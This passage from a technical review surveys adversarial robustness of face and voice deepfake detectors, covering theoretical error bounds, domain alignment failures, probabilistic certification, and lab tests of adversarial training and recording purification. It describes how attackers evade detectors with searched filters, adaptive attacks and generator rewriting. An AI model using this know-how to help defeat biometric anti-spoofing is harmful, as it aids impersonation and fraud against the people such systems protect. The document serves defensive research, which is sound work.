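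Yang and colleagues then measured the gap in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by up to 0.031. The other three datasets also had wide enough gaps, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

This argument is weaker for biometrics. The datasets contained digits, house numbers and everyday objects, whereas forgers try to make fakes as close as possible to genuine samples. Distance was also defined as the largest difference at any single pixel, so one pixel could make two images count as far apart.

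A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable in practice. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 paper, describes tasks for which a fully robust classifier exists and ordinary training finds an accurate one, but learning a robust one takes more data. Yang and colleagues' own networks still showed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On images of house numbers, clean accuracy was 95.9% with ordinary training and 91.7% with adversarial training. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

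Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers whose decision boundary can take any shape. If the best possible boundary is smooth, adversarial training moves it by at most a constant times ε, the size of the allowed change to an input. If the boundary has corners, the limit is a constant times √ε. Even a small move can cause many errors if many samples lie near the boundary. The proof for finite data may need as many as 1/ε³ᵈ samples, where d is the number of values in each input. With ε = 0.1 and ten values, that is 10³⁰ samples, and a small colour photograph has almost 200,000 values.

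*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Whether a biometric detector can avoid it depends largely on how close the fakes are to genuine samples, which differs between a printed photo and a good voice clone.

### Robustness to one kind of change

A detector that withstands one kind of change may be more vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same artificial task with two attackers. One changes every cue slightly, and the other can concentrate a fixed total amount of change on a single cue. A classifier that relies on the strong cue withstands the first attacker but not the second, which can reverse that cue, while a classifier that averages the weak cues withstands only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's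 error, averaged over the two attackers, is at least 50%, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

They proved a similar conflict between resisting faint noise and resisting small shifts or rotations of the image. Both matter for face detectors, since faces are rarely in exactly the same place in the picture.

Tramèr and Boneh note that their artificial data are much simpler than real data, so the proofs do not show that the conflict is inevitable for faces or voices. Their experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 suggest that it is common in practice. Networks trained on whichever kind of change was worst for each image usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single kind. One digit network seemed to resist three kinds of noise, but reached only 52% accuracy against attacks that do not use gradients, partly because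 of gradient masking. Combining noise with a small shift did more damage than either change alone.

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation needed to train against several kinds of change to an input by using only some of them at each step. The developer still has to list the kinds in advance, and an attacker can use one that isn't listed.

### The limit set by good fakes

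Even without adversarial changes, a detector cannot separate fakes from genuine samples if the two are too alike. In *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, Agarwal and Varshney (2019) treated detection as a statistical test of whether an image came from the distribution of genuine images or a generator's. Their measures of the difference between the two distributions include total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same sample.

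Their results are upper limits on the error of the best possible test. For TV, the limit is (1 − D²)ⁿᐟ², where D is the smallest distance from genuine images that the generator can reach and n is the number of pixels. With D = 0.01 and a million pixels, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the best test would almost never fail. But the formula assumes that pixels are independent, and neighbouring pixels are usually alike. If a million pixels carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the limit would be 0.61, which is no guarantee because a coin toss has an error of 0.5.

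Total variation also gives a lower limit on error. A detector accepts some set of samples and rejects the rest. Call the probability of acceptance P for a bona fide sample and Q for a fake. The false reject rate is then 1 − P and the false accept rate is Q, so their sum is 1 − (P − Q). Since P − Q cannot exceed the total variation distance:

false reject rate + false accept rate ≥ 1 − TV

If the distance is 0.2, the two rates sum to at least 0.8. The EER is then at least 40%, and a detector that rejects 1% of genuine users accepts at least 79% of fakes. This limit applies to every possible set of accepted samples, and training only chooses among these sets, so more data, a larger network or any form of adversarial learning cannot remove it. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) also proves that processing the samples, which would include compression or feature extraction, cannot increase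 the distance.

Nobody knows the distance between real faces or voices and the best current fakes. Test results can show that it is large. If a detector's two error rates are both 5%, the distance for those samples is at least about 0.9, allowing for sampling error. A poor result does not show that the distance is small, because the detector may be bad. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading detectors did very poorly on modern face deepfakes, but a detector trained on those deepfakes might do better.

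The bound applies only to the signal that the detector receives. If the detector also gets a depth measurement, proof that an approved camera took the picture, or a response to an unpredictable request, the bound depends on the distance between genuine and fake combinations of all the signals. This distance is at least as large as for the image alone, since a detector can always ignore the extra signals. For the injected genuine footage that Xu and colleagues describe, the image alone gives a distance of 0.

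Testing several samples can also improve detection. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples. For a TV distance of 0.2, that is about 25 samples, up to a constant factor. A login usually provides one short recording or video, and successive frames are far from independent.

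### When aligning domains backfires

Domain-adversarial training, which uses gradient reversal to hide a sample's domain, takes much of its justification from a bound by Ben-David and others. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

error on the new domain ≤ error on the known domain + ½ × distance between the domains + λ*

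The distance reflects how well classifiers of the chosen type can tell the domains apart. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve across the two domains. Domain-adversarial training reduces the first two terms but can increase λ*, which developers cannot measure without labelled samples from the new domain.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each sample is a single number and the two domains can stand for two cameras. Values from the old camera lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are bona fide. Values from the new camera lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are bona fide. A detector that accepts everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either camera.

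Now suppose that training aligns the cameras by adding 1 to every old value and subtracting 1 from every new one. Both sets of values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But a value of 0.7 comes from a bona fide sample on the old camera and from a fake on the new one. Whatever a detector decides about a value, it is right for one camera and wrong for the other. Its error rates on the two cameras sum to 100%, so a detector that is perfect on the old camera is always wrong on the new one.

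This extreme result requires a cue whose meaning reverses between cameras. That could happen to some extent if, for example, fakes look blurrier than real faces on one camera and sharper on another.

Alignment also causes errors when the share of fakes differs between domains, because a detector using perfectly aligned features flags the same share of samples in both. Suppose half the training samples are fakes, but only one in 1,000 logins in deployment is. A detector that is perfect in training flags half of all logins in deployment, so it is wrong on at least 49.9% of them. The general formula that Zhao and colleagues proved gives a weaker lower bound of about 15% for this case. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls alignment methods "fundamentally flawed" when the shares differ.

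Developers can balance the classes in labelled training datasets, but not in unlabelled traffic. Aligning only the bona fide samples, as Jia and colleagues do, avoids the problem of unequal class proportions but relies on bona fide faces being similar across cameras. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that success on a new domain often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

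Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained digit classifiers with gradient reversal. In four experiments, accuracy on the new domain rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the known domain kept improving. A developer without labelled samples from the new domain would not notice the decline.

### Guarantees for voice detectors

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter a model's decision. The linear detector in the previous section has a simple certificate. If an attacker can move the score by at most 0.2, any sample that scores more than 0.2 from the threshold is safe. For neural networks, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative, so they may fail to certify samples that are safe.

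Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, offer a weaker guarantee that covers more kinds of change. Their method, PV-VASM, runs the detector on many random versions of a recording, for example with different background noise, and uses the scores to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the detector misclassifies a random version. PV-VASM can also draw recordings from a speech generator and bound the probability that one passes as bona fide. It needs only the detector's scores, so it works with any detector.

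The table shows how many of 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5 had an error bound below 1% when tested with one detector. The detector classified all 300 correctly before any change.

| Random change | Share of recordings with a bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies | 99% |
| Moderate changes in volume | 98.7% |
| Changes in pitch | 61.3% |
| Background noise | 37–39% |
| Simulated room echo | 8.7% |

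The bounds for synthetic speech were much higher, ranging from 13.5% to 52.4% across six speech generators. Further training on a tenth of each generator's output lowered them to between 5.8% and 26.6%. These are upper bounds, so the true rates may be much lower. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a high bound can be hard to interpret, because either the detector may be weak or the estimate may be loose.

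The guarantee can also fail by chance. The researchers aimed for at most a one-in-a-million risk that a bound is too low, but five of the six bounds after further training missed that target, with an estimated risk of about 0.4% in the worst case. The estimate relies on an approximation that breaks down when the detector's scores vary widely.

PV-VASM's most important omission for security is that it gives no guarantee against adversarial examples. If one version in a million fools the detector, random sampling will rarely find it and the bound can be very low, but an attacker who computes changes against the detector may find it easily. The bounds for synthetic speech apply only to the generators and texts that the testers sampled, so a new generator needs a new test.

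## Laboratory tests of adversarial training on voice detectors

Where proofs give no guarantee against adversarial examples, developers have to rely on experiments. Typically, researchers train a voice detector against an attack, attack it, and compare its errors with those of a detector trained normally. Some experiments have shown very large improvements. Their relevance to a working system depends mostly on how much the fakes and attacks in the test differ from those in training.

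### Early tests with familiar attacks

Wu and colleagues ran one of the first tests of adversarial training on voice detectors in 2020. They built two neural networks, SENet and VGG, modelled on entries to the ASVspoof 2019 challenge. Both classified more than 99.9% of unaltered test recordings correctly, but white-box adversarial changes to the recordings cut accuracy to 48.32% for SENet and 37.06% for VGG. After training on clean recordings and then on altered ones, the networks classified 92.40% and 98.60% of altered recordings correctly. Accuracy on unaltered recordings stayed at 99.99% for VGG and slipped from 99.97% to 99.75% for SENet, a small drop that still raised SENet's error rate about eightfold.

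The test design favoured the defence. Wu and colleagues tested on the ASVspoof 2019 development set, whose fakes come from the same speech generators as the training fakes, because they wanted the two sets to be similar. They did not use the evaluation set, which includes fakes from generators that do not appear in the training data. They also used the same type of attack in training and testing. It is unclear from their description whether they recomputed the test attacks against the retrained networks or reused the old ones. If they reused them, the 92.40% measures only how well attacks on the old network transfer to the new one.

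Accuracy is also a poor measure here. The development set contains almost nine fakes for every genuine recording, so a detector that labelled everything fake would be right about 90% of the time under any attack. The clean results show that the retrained networks did not do this on ordinary recordings, but the 92.40% accuracy under attack does not distinguish accepted fakes from rejected speakers.

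In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) pooled three datasets with fakes from over 100 generation methods. They ran three kinds of white-box attack, each at three strengths, on three detectors. They then adversarially trained one of the detectors, LCNN, a small network common in voice detection. Before this training, its average equal error rate (EER) under attack was 78.7%, worse than guessing.

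Kawa and colleagues use a method they call adaptive training, which is unrelated to adaptive attacks. At each training step, it picks one of the attacks or leaves the recordings unaltered. Attacks that recently caused high losses are more likely to be picked. The method needs safeguards because losses are high early in training, and one or two attacks can then crowd out the rest. When it no longer reserved a share for unaltered recordings and no longer changed the selection chances gradually, it did worse than picking attacks at random.

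Adversarial training lowered the average EER under white-box attack from 78.7% to 12.5% but raised the EER on clean audio from 2.3% to 8.8%. At the equal-error thresholds for clean audio, the original detector would reject about one genuine speaker in 44, and the adversarially trained one about one in 11. Kawa and colleagues considered 8.8% satisfactory, but the increase would be a serious drawback for a system that rarely encounters adversarial examples.

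Adversarial training also helps less if the attacker lacks access to the detector. Kawa and colleagues ran 18 tests with attacks made for the other two detectors. Adversarial training reduced the average equal error rate only from 12.8% to 11.3%, and increased the rate in nine of the tests. Most of the attacks in those nine had done little damage to the original detector, so the error that training added on unattacked audio outweighed its benefit.

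Kawa and colleagues tested the detector against the same white-box attacks they used in training, and they also used accuracy under these attacks to decide which version to keep. The study therefore gives good evidence that one small detector can learn to withstand several known attacks at once. It does not show how well the detector would withstand a fourth attack or detect fakes from a new speech generator.

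### Training on part of the frequency range

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, tried to avoid losing accuracy on unaltered recordings by restricting the changes made in training. They first tested RawNet3, a leading detector, on recordings with the low frequencies removed, raising the cut-off step by step. Its accuracy held up until the cut-off reached about 4,000 Hz for real speech and about 6,000 Hz for fakes. This suggested that the detector relied mainly on high frequencies, which an attacker can change without anyone noticing because they matter little to human listeners.

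Their method searches for harmful changes only between 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, altering the strength of each frequency but not its timing. The detector trains on clean and altered recordings together, with a weight on each loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for images. Overall accuracy was best when the loss on altered recordings had a tenth of the weight of the loss on clean ones. Increasing that weight did not consistently improve robustness and could reduce accuracy on clean recordings.

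Zhang and colleagues combined this with a new training set of about 1.3 million recordings, which they collected themselves, and with random everyday distortions, such as noise and filtering, applied during training. The table shows what each step added. All four versions of RawNet3 used the new training set.

| Training | Genuine recordings accepted, no attack | Fakes caught, no attack | Fakes caught, attack on the waveform | Fakes caught, attack on frequencies |
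|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 75.9% | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| With random distortions | 97.6% | 94.7% | 66.1% | 57.3% |
| With random distortions and adversarial training on the whole waveform | 94.7% | 82.5% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| With random distortions and frequency-selective adversarial training | 97.5% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement came from random distortions, which raised the share of fakes caught under the waveform attack by 62.6 percentage points. Frequency-selective training added another 21.9 points and barely reduced performance on unattacked recordings in this test set. On ASVspoof 2019 data, however, the full method caught more fakes than ordinary RawNet3 but also rejected more genuine recordings (5.0% compared with 3.0%).

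The third row is surprising because the detector did worse than before under the kind of attack it had trained against. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changes to the whole waveform disrupt most of the cues that separate real speech from fake. But Kawa and colleagues also altered the audio directly and obtained large gains, so the failure may come from this detector or from how the training was set up. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary adversarial training cannot work on voice.

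The main tests used a very short search for harmful changes, so an attacker who searches longer might do better than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues recommend the frequency range that did best of the four they compared, but they compared them on the same test set that produced their main results. Traditional telephone lines carry almost nothing above 4,000 Hz, so a detector cannot use cues from the protected range on those calls.

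Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, applied a similar idea to a detector built on Whisper, a large speech recognition model. They tested it on fakes from commercial generators that were absent from the training data. Training with adversarial changes to the high frequencies lowered the EER on clean recordings from 1.19% to 0.91%. Changes to the full range gave 1.15%, and changes to the low frequencies gave 1.28%. When the researchers added noise or altered the speed and volume of the test recordings, the EER was 2.44% with high-frequency training and 3.57% without it. These figures don't cover adaptive attacks, which the researchers tested separately.

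In this case adversarial training reduced the clean error, plausibly because small changes to the high frequencies discourage the detector from relying on fragile cues there, which unfamiliar generators often lack. It is harder to explain why training on the same noise, speed and volume changes as in the test raised the EER on distorted recordings to 4.68%, when random distortions were the most useful component for Zhang and colleagues. The distortions used for comparison may have been too strong or badly balanced, which would exaggerate the new method's advantage.

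### How far hardening carries over

A defender cannot train a detector on every possible change to a recording, so it matters whether training on one change also protects against others. In *DeePen*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) retrained one detector separately on each of 17 ordinary distortions, such as echo, background noise and MP3 compression, and tested each version on all 17 using ASVspoof 2019 recordings.

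The original detector averaged 82.0% accuracy across the tests. Retraining on a single distortion raised this by 0.2 to 4.4 points, and retraining on all 17 raised it by 12.9 points to 94.9%. Accuracy on undistorted recordings was 99.4% before retraining and hardly changed afterwards.

Training on a single distortion mainly helped against that distortion and close relatives. Training on pitch changes improved accuracy on pitch changes by 23.1 points and on speed changes by 29.1 points, and training on speed changes also helped with both. Training on any of several kinds of noise also helped against the others. Training on echo improved accuracy on echo by 32.6 points, but training on any other distortion improved it by at most 6.0. Some training slightly reduced accuracy on other distortions. For example, training on background music lowered accuracy on pitch-corrected voices by 4.9 points.

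Müller and colleagues found that retraining on nine of the distortions worked almost as well as retraining on all 17, with a gain of 12.6 points. However, they chose the nine using the results for all 17, so the test does not show how well the detector would handle a distortion outside the list. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruptions* reports that well-chosen distortions in training can improve robustness to unseen ones. Both findings concern random distortions, which are easier to withstand than changes an attacker has searched for.

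Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe ROGUE, a system in which a language model selects which of several detection tools to run on a recording and when to stop. During training, an opponent learns which types of distortion most often lead to a wrong answer and uses those more often, so the language model has to find combinations of tools that still work.

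ROGUE averaged 91% accuracy across 15 distortions, compared with 88% for the same system trained without the opponent and 89% for the best single detectors. Training with the opponent helped most on recordings that were sped up or slowed down, raising accuracy from 68% to 77%. Audio compressed by a neural network remained the hardest case, at 67% with the opponent and 62% without it. On undistorted recordings from eight datasets, ROGUE scored 95%, up from 92% without the opponent, but two single detectors reached 97%.

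The opponent can only pick from a fixed list of distortions. When Li and colleagues removed one type of neural compression from the list, average accuracy on distorted recordings fell from 74% to 68% in a separate comparison. They did not test changes computed against ROGUE itself, so its results are relevant to rough recording conditions but provide little evidence about adversarial examples.

### Training against worst-case filters

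*Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters* (Alavi, 2026) reports a more demanding test of whether training a detector against a change found by search protects it from an attacker who searches again. The change is a filter, which works like an equaliser, making some frequencies louder and others quieter throughout a recording. The attacker has full access to the detector and learns a single filter that makes the detector classify its fakes as genuine. ASVspoof 5 included attacks of this kind.

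Alavi used ASVspoof 2019 data to train a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. The filter attack raised the detector's EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 evaluation recordings. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech found online, the attack raised the EER from 11.0% to 37.2%.

The defence keeps a bank of eight filters during training and leaves the attacker's method unchanged in the later tests. In slightly simplified form, the detector's objective is:

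min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, h(x), y) ] + λ × C

Here h(x) is the recording after passing through a filter chosen at random from the bank. The symbols θ, L, x and y mean the same as in the adversarial training objective. The last term, C, which Alavi calls a consistency loss, is large when filtering changes the detector's internal representation of a recording, and λ sets its weight.

Training adjusts the detector to reduce the loss and the filters to increase it. Half of the eight filters learn to make fakes look genuine, and the other half learn to make genuine speech look fake. Training applies every filter to both genuine and fake recordings, so the detector cannot learn to recognise a fake by the filter used on it. A limit on each filter's energy keeps the changes moderate, and occasional resets stop the filters from becoming too similar.

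The method updates the detector and the filters in the same computation, so it avoids the computationally intensive separate search of standard adversarial training. One pass through the training data took 6.9 minutes, compared with 6.7 minutes with random filters and 4.4 minutes for ordinary training.

Alavi compared the worst-case filters with random filters of the same length and energy, using the consistency loss with both. Alavi preregistered the two studies, fixing the hypotheses, data and tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. This prevents a researcher from running many comparisons and presenting the most flattering one as the main result.

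The first study did not support the hypothesis. Its main measure was the average EER over four tests: telephone recordings, compressed recordings, unaltered In-the-Wild recordings, and ASVspoof 2019 recordings under the filter attack. The average was 6.77% with worst-case filters and 5.86% with random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.71 to +1.51 points, which includes zero. Under the filter attack alone, the EERs were almost equal, at 6.92% and 6.73%.

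The results suggested an explanation. Alavi had chosen each method's energy limit on validation data, where the attack used fakes from the same speech generators as the training data. This led to a high limit for the worst-case filters, but they did better with lower limits on every test set. Alavi noticed this pattern only after seeing the test results, so it needed a fresh test.

The second study used the lower limits for both methods and added five new training runs to the five from the first study. Its main test was the filter attack on In-the-Wild, which was new to all the detectors. Across the ten runs, the average EER was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random ones, a difference of 8.02 points (confidence interval 4.78 to 10.57). Worst-case filters did better in nine of the ten runs. In the five new runs alone, the difference was 7.06 points.

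The comparison with other kinds of training is less firm because Alavi did not preregister most of it. The table averages EER over the first five runs, so the worst-case figure on In-the-Wild is 27.8% instead of 28.7%.

| Training | Filter attack, ASVspoof 2019 | Filter attack, In-the-Wild | No attack, ASVspoof 2019 | No attack, telephone recordings | No attack, compressed recordings | No attack, In-the-Wild |
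|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 37.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| Random filters | 8.7% | 36.7% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1% | 27.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training with additive noise | 6.4% | 44.9% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

Random filters almost halved the error under attack on ASVspoof 2019 recordings but made practically no difference on In-the-Wild. Adversarial training with additive noise, the usual defence, did well on ASVspoof 2019 but made the detector more vulnerable on In-the-Wild, where the EER was 7.7 points higher than with standard training. Alavi used only one simple, untuned version of noise training, so a better one might close some of the gap.

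Training with worst-case filters did 9.5 points better than standard training on In-the-Wild, but the advantage appeared in only four of the five runs and was not statistically significant. The only preregistered comparison with the standard detector used the first study's version of the method. Under the filter attack on ASVspoof 2019, that version lowered the EER from 14.0% to 6.9% and did better than the standard detector in all five runs.

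All three defences raised the clean error on every test. Worst-case filters tripled the clean EER on ASVspoof 2019, from 0.5% to 1.5%, and added about 2 points on In-the-Wild. In the second study's new runs, worst-case filters also gave higher clean errors than random filters, by 2.14 points on In-the-Wild and 0.79 on compressed recordings. The improvement under attack is only partial, and the remaining EER of 28.7% is still far too high for a security system.

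Several checks make the result more credible. A detector that rejected all filtered audio would do well in these tests, because the attacker filters only fakes. Alavi therefore also applied the attack filter to genuine recordings, and the two methods had similar EERs, 24.7% for worst-case filters and 25.5% for random ones. Attacks made for the standard detector also harmed the hardened detectors less than attacks made directly for them, as expected without gradient masking.

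However, the attack had not reached its full strength. When Alavi ran the search three times as long on two of the training runs, the EER rose from 32.3% to 36.1% with worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% with random ones. The gap between the methods remained, but the 28.7% figure understates what a determined attacker could achieve. The study also covers only one detector and one training dataset, and its main finding applies only to training with the consistency loss.

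### Choosing when to stop training

A further exploratory study by Alavi complicates the case for adversarial training. Developers usually save a copy of a detector, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data and keep the one that does best on validation data. In the studies so far, the validation fakes came from the same speech generators as the training fakes. In this study, Alavi chose the checkpoint using fakes from generators not used in training, then tested it on fakes from a third group of generators. All of these fakes came from ASVspoof 5.

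| Training | Filter attack, usual checkpoint | No attack, usual checkpoint | Filter attack, checkpoint chosen on unfamiliar generators | No attack, checkpoint chosen on unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.4% | 10.5% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| Random filters | 33.7% | 13.3% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training with additive noise | 33.7% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 7.4% |

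With the usual checkpoint, every hardened detector did much better under attack than the standard one. With the new checkpoint, the standard detector had an EER of 18.3% under attack, about the same as the 19.5% of the detector hardened with worst-case filters, and its clean EER was half as high.

Across all 48 training runs in this study, the new rule picked checkpoints after an average of 1.6 passes through the data, compared with 7.1 under the usual rule. This is probably because longer training teaches the detector quirks of the generators in its training data, which an attacker can easily hide. Adversarial training with the usual checkpoint may partly be a compute-heavy way of limiting this overfitting.

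The new rule scores each checkpoint partly by its error under a short version of the filter attack, so the developer still has to know which kind of attack to expect. The standard detector also came from a longer training run than the others, although its first few passes were almost the same. Alavi did only three runs of each method and took all the recordings for choosing checkpoints and testing from one dataset, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

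In another control, Alavi trained a detector with eight random filters that never changed. With the usual checkpoint, it did as well under the filter attack as the detector trained with worst-case filters. The worst-case detector's small advantage over one trained with constantly changing random filters therefore came from reusing the same filters for longer, not from searching for harmful ones. The search did help in two other cases, where the detector trained with fixed random filters did worse than the worst-case detector. The gap was 7.6 points with the new checkpoint rule, and 10.3 points with the usual one against a more flexible, non-linear filter attack.

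Earlier studies that kept the usual checkpoint may thus have overstated the benefit of adversarial training, because they compared it with an ordinary detector that had been trained for too long. The results from Wu, Kawa, Zhang and their colleagues do not rule this out.

### Cleaning the recording instead

Other defences process the recording before detection and leave the detector unchanged. Besides adversarial training, Wu and colleagues tested smoothing, which replaces each input value with an average or median of its neighbours. Without retraining, smoothing raised accuracy on altered recordings from 48.32% to about 82% for SENet and from 37.06% to between 93% and 94% for VGG. It requires almost no computation, but Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about it.

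*SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different attack, in which a generator rewrites a whole fake recording so that detectors accept it. The attack reduced the average accuracy of seven detectors from 95–99% to 38–60%, depending on the dataset. SHIELD passes every recording through its own generator and compares the input with the output. The idea is that a genuine recording acquires new traces, while a fake that already carries a generator's traces changes less.

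SHIELD's average accuracy was above 98% on each of three datasets, even when the attacker's generator differed from its own. Uddin and colleagues also tested earlier defences against the same attacks. The method of Wu and colleagues was 53% to 68% accurate, and that of Kawa and colleagues 60% to 85%. Those methods were designed for small changes found by search, not for rewritten recordings, so the comparison mainly shows that protection against the first kind of attack does not extend to the second. The attacking generators were trained against ordinary detectors, and Uddin and colleagues report no test with a generator trained against SHIELD, so the 98% figures may not hold against an attacker who knows about it.

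Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested a defence of this type with an adaptive attack. The defence adds enough noise to the recording to drown out small adversarial changes. It then reconstructs the sound without the noise, using a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data. Too little noise leaves the adversarial change in place, and too much removes the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs.

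Kayhan and Yan's solution is to treat recordings differently:

1. The system cleans the recording lightly and measures how much the detector's score changes.
2. If the score changes little, the detector judges the original recording.
3. If the score changes a lot, which suggests an adversarial change, the system cleans the recording more strongly and the detector judges the result.

The study compared selective cleaning with nine other ways of processing the input, including uniform cleaning, which treats every recording alike. In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence. Selective cleaning had the best overall results for all three detectors and raised the EER on unattacked recordings by less than one point. The test favoured it somewhat, because its settings were chosen using development data with the same three types of attack.

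In a second test, the attacker computed the changes against the detector and the defence together. The table gives the EER under one type of attack for two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST. The first test used 600 fakes and the second used 120, so small differences mean little.

| Defence | AASIST, attacker unaware of the defence | AASIST, adaptive attack | RawGAT-ST, attacker unaware of the defence | RawGAT-ST, adaptive attack |
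|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 64.2% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the sound values | 4.1% | 16.7% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Removing very high and very low frequencies | 8.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Averaging over many noisy copies | 18.4% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Uniform cleaning | 9.2% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Selective cleaning | 4.3% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 13.3% |

Every defence in the table did worse against the adaptive attack. For AASIST, the EER with selective cleaning rose from 4.3% to 25.0%, and rounding the sound values worked better. The weak point was choosing which recordings to clean strongly. The system flagged over 90% of altered recordings when the attacker was unaware of it, but only about a third under the adaptive attack.

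Selective cleaning still helped, since AASIST's EER was 64.2% without any defence. But Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer search might do more damage. Their search was limited because each step of an adaptive attack requires running the whole cleaning process several times. Wu and colleagues' early smoothing results probably overstate the protection in the same way, because they assumed an attacker unaware of the defence.

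None of the nine alternatives was adversarial training, so the experiment does not show whether cleaning a recording works better than retraining the detector. Cleaning is much slower in use. On a workstation graphics card, the system averaged 8 to 15 seconds to process an unaltered recording, depending on the detector, and 31 to 52 seconds for an altered one. Adversarial training requires extra computation before deployment but adds no time to each login.

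## Laboratory tests of adversarial training on face detectors

Adversarial training can lead an ordinary image classifier to rely on an object's shape, which small changes cannot alter, instead of faint pixel patterns. A face detector may not have this option, because a good deepfake already has the shape of a real face and may differ only in faint traces. For this reason, *Deepfake Media Forensics* (2024), a review of the field, called it an open problem whether adversarial training's benefits extend to deepfake detection. Later tests suggest that they do for familiar attacks on familiar kinds of face, but mostly not for other attacks or faces.

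### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five deepfake detectors normally and then retrained them with eleven mixtures of adversarial examples. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance, three ways an attacker's materials may differ from the defender's. All training used FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real videos and fakes made with four manipulation methods. The tests used other videos from FaceForensics++ and from Celeb-DF, whose fakes were made with a face-swapping method that FaceForensics++ lacks.

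The adversarial examples came from three attacks. One searches for a harmful change in a single step, another does so in several steps, and the third was designed for deepfake detectors and changes both pixels and frequencies. A fifth of each hardened detector's training images were adversarial and the rest were clean.

In every test, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one detector and tries them on the defender's. The two detectors have either the same architecture or different ones, and the faces come from either FaceForensics++ or Celeb-DF, which makes four cases. Both sides' detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, so in the Celeb-DF cases, which the paper calls "cross-dataset", only the test faces are new. These cases therefore represent an attack with an unfamiliar kind of fake, and provide little evidence about an attacker who lacks the defender's training data.

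The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks.

| Adversarial examples in training | Same architecture, familiar faces | Different architecture, familiar faces | Same architecture, unfamiliar faces | Different architecture, unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Single-step attack | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
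| Multi-step attack | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Pixel-and-frequency attack | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, computed on all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar faces, every kind of adversarial training helped, and training on all three attacks almost eliminated the threat from an attacker using the same architecture as the detector. When the attacker's architecture differed, training on examples from all five architectures gave the best protection. Some results were still worse than the average, and one detector misclassified 21.4% of the images altered by the pixel-and-frequency attack.

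On Celeb-DF, training on all three attacks made the detectors more vulnerable than they were with no defence. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the adversarial patterns in their training data. Training on the pixel-and-frequency attack alone lowered the attacks' success rate in both Celeb-DF cases, but only by a few percentage points.

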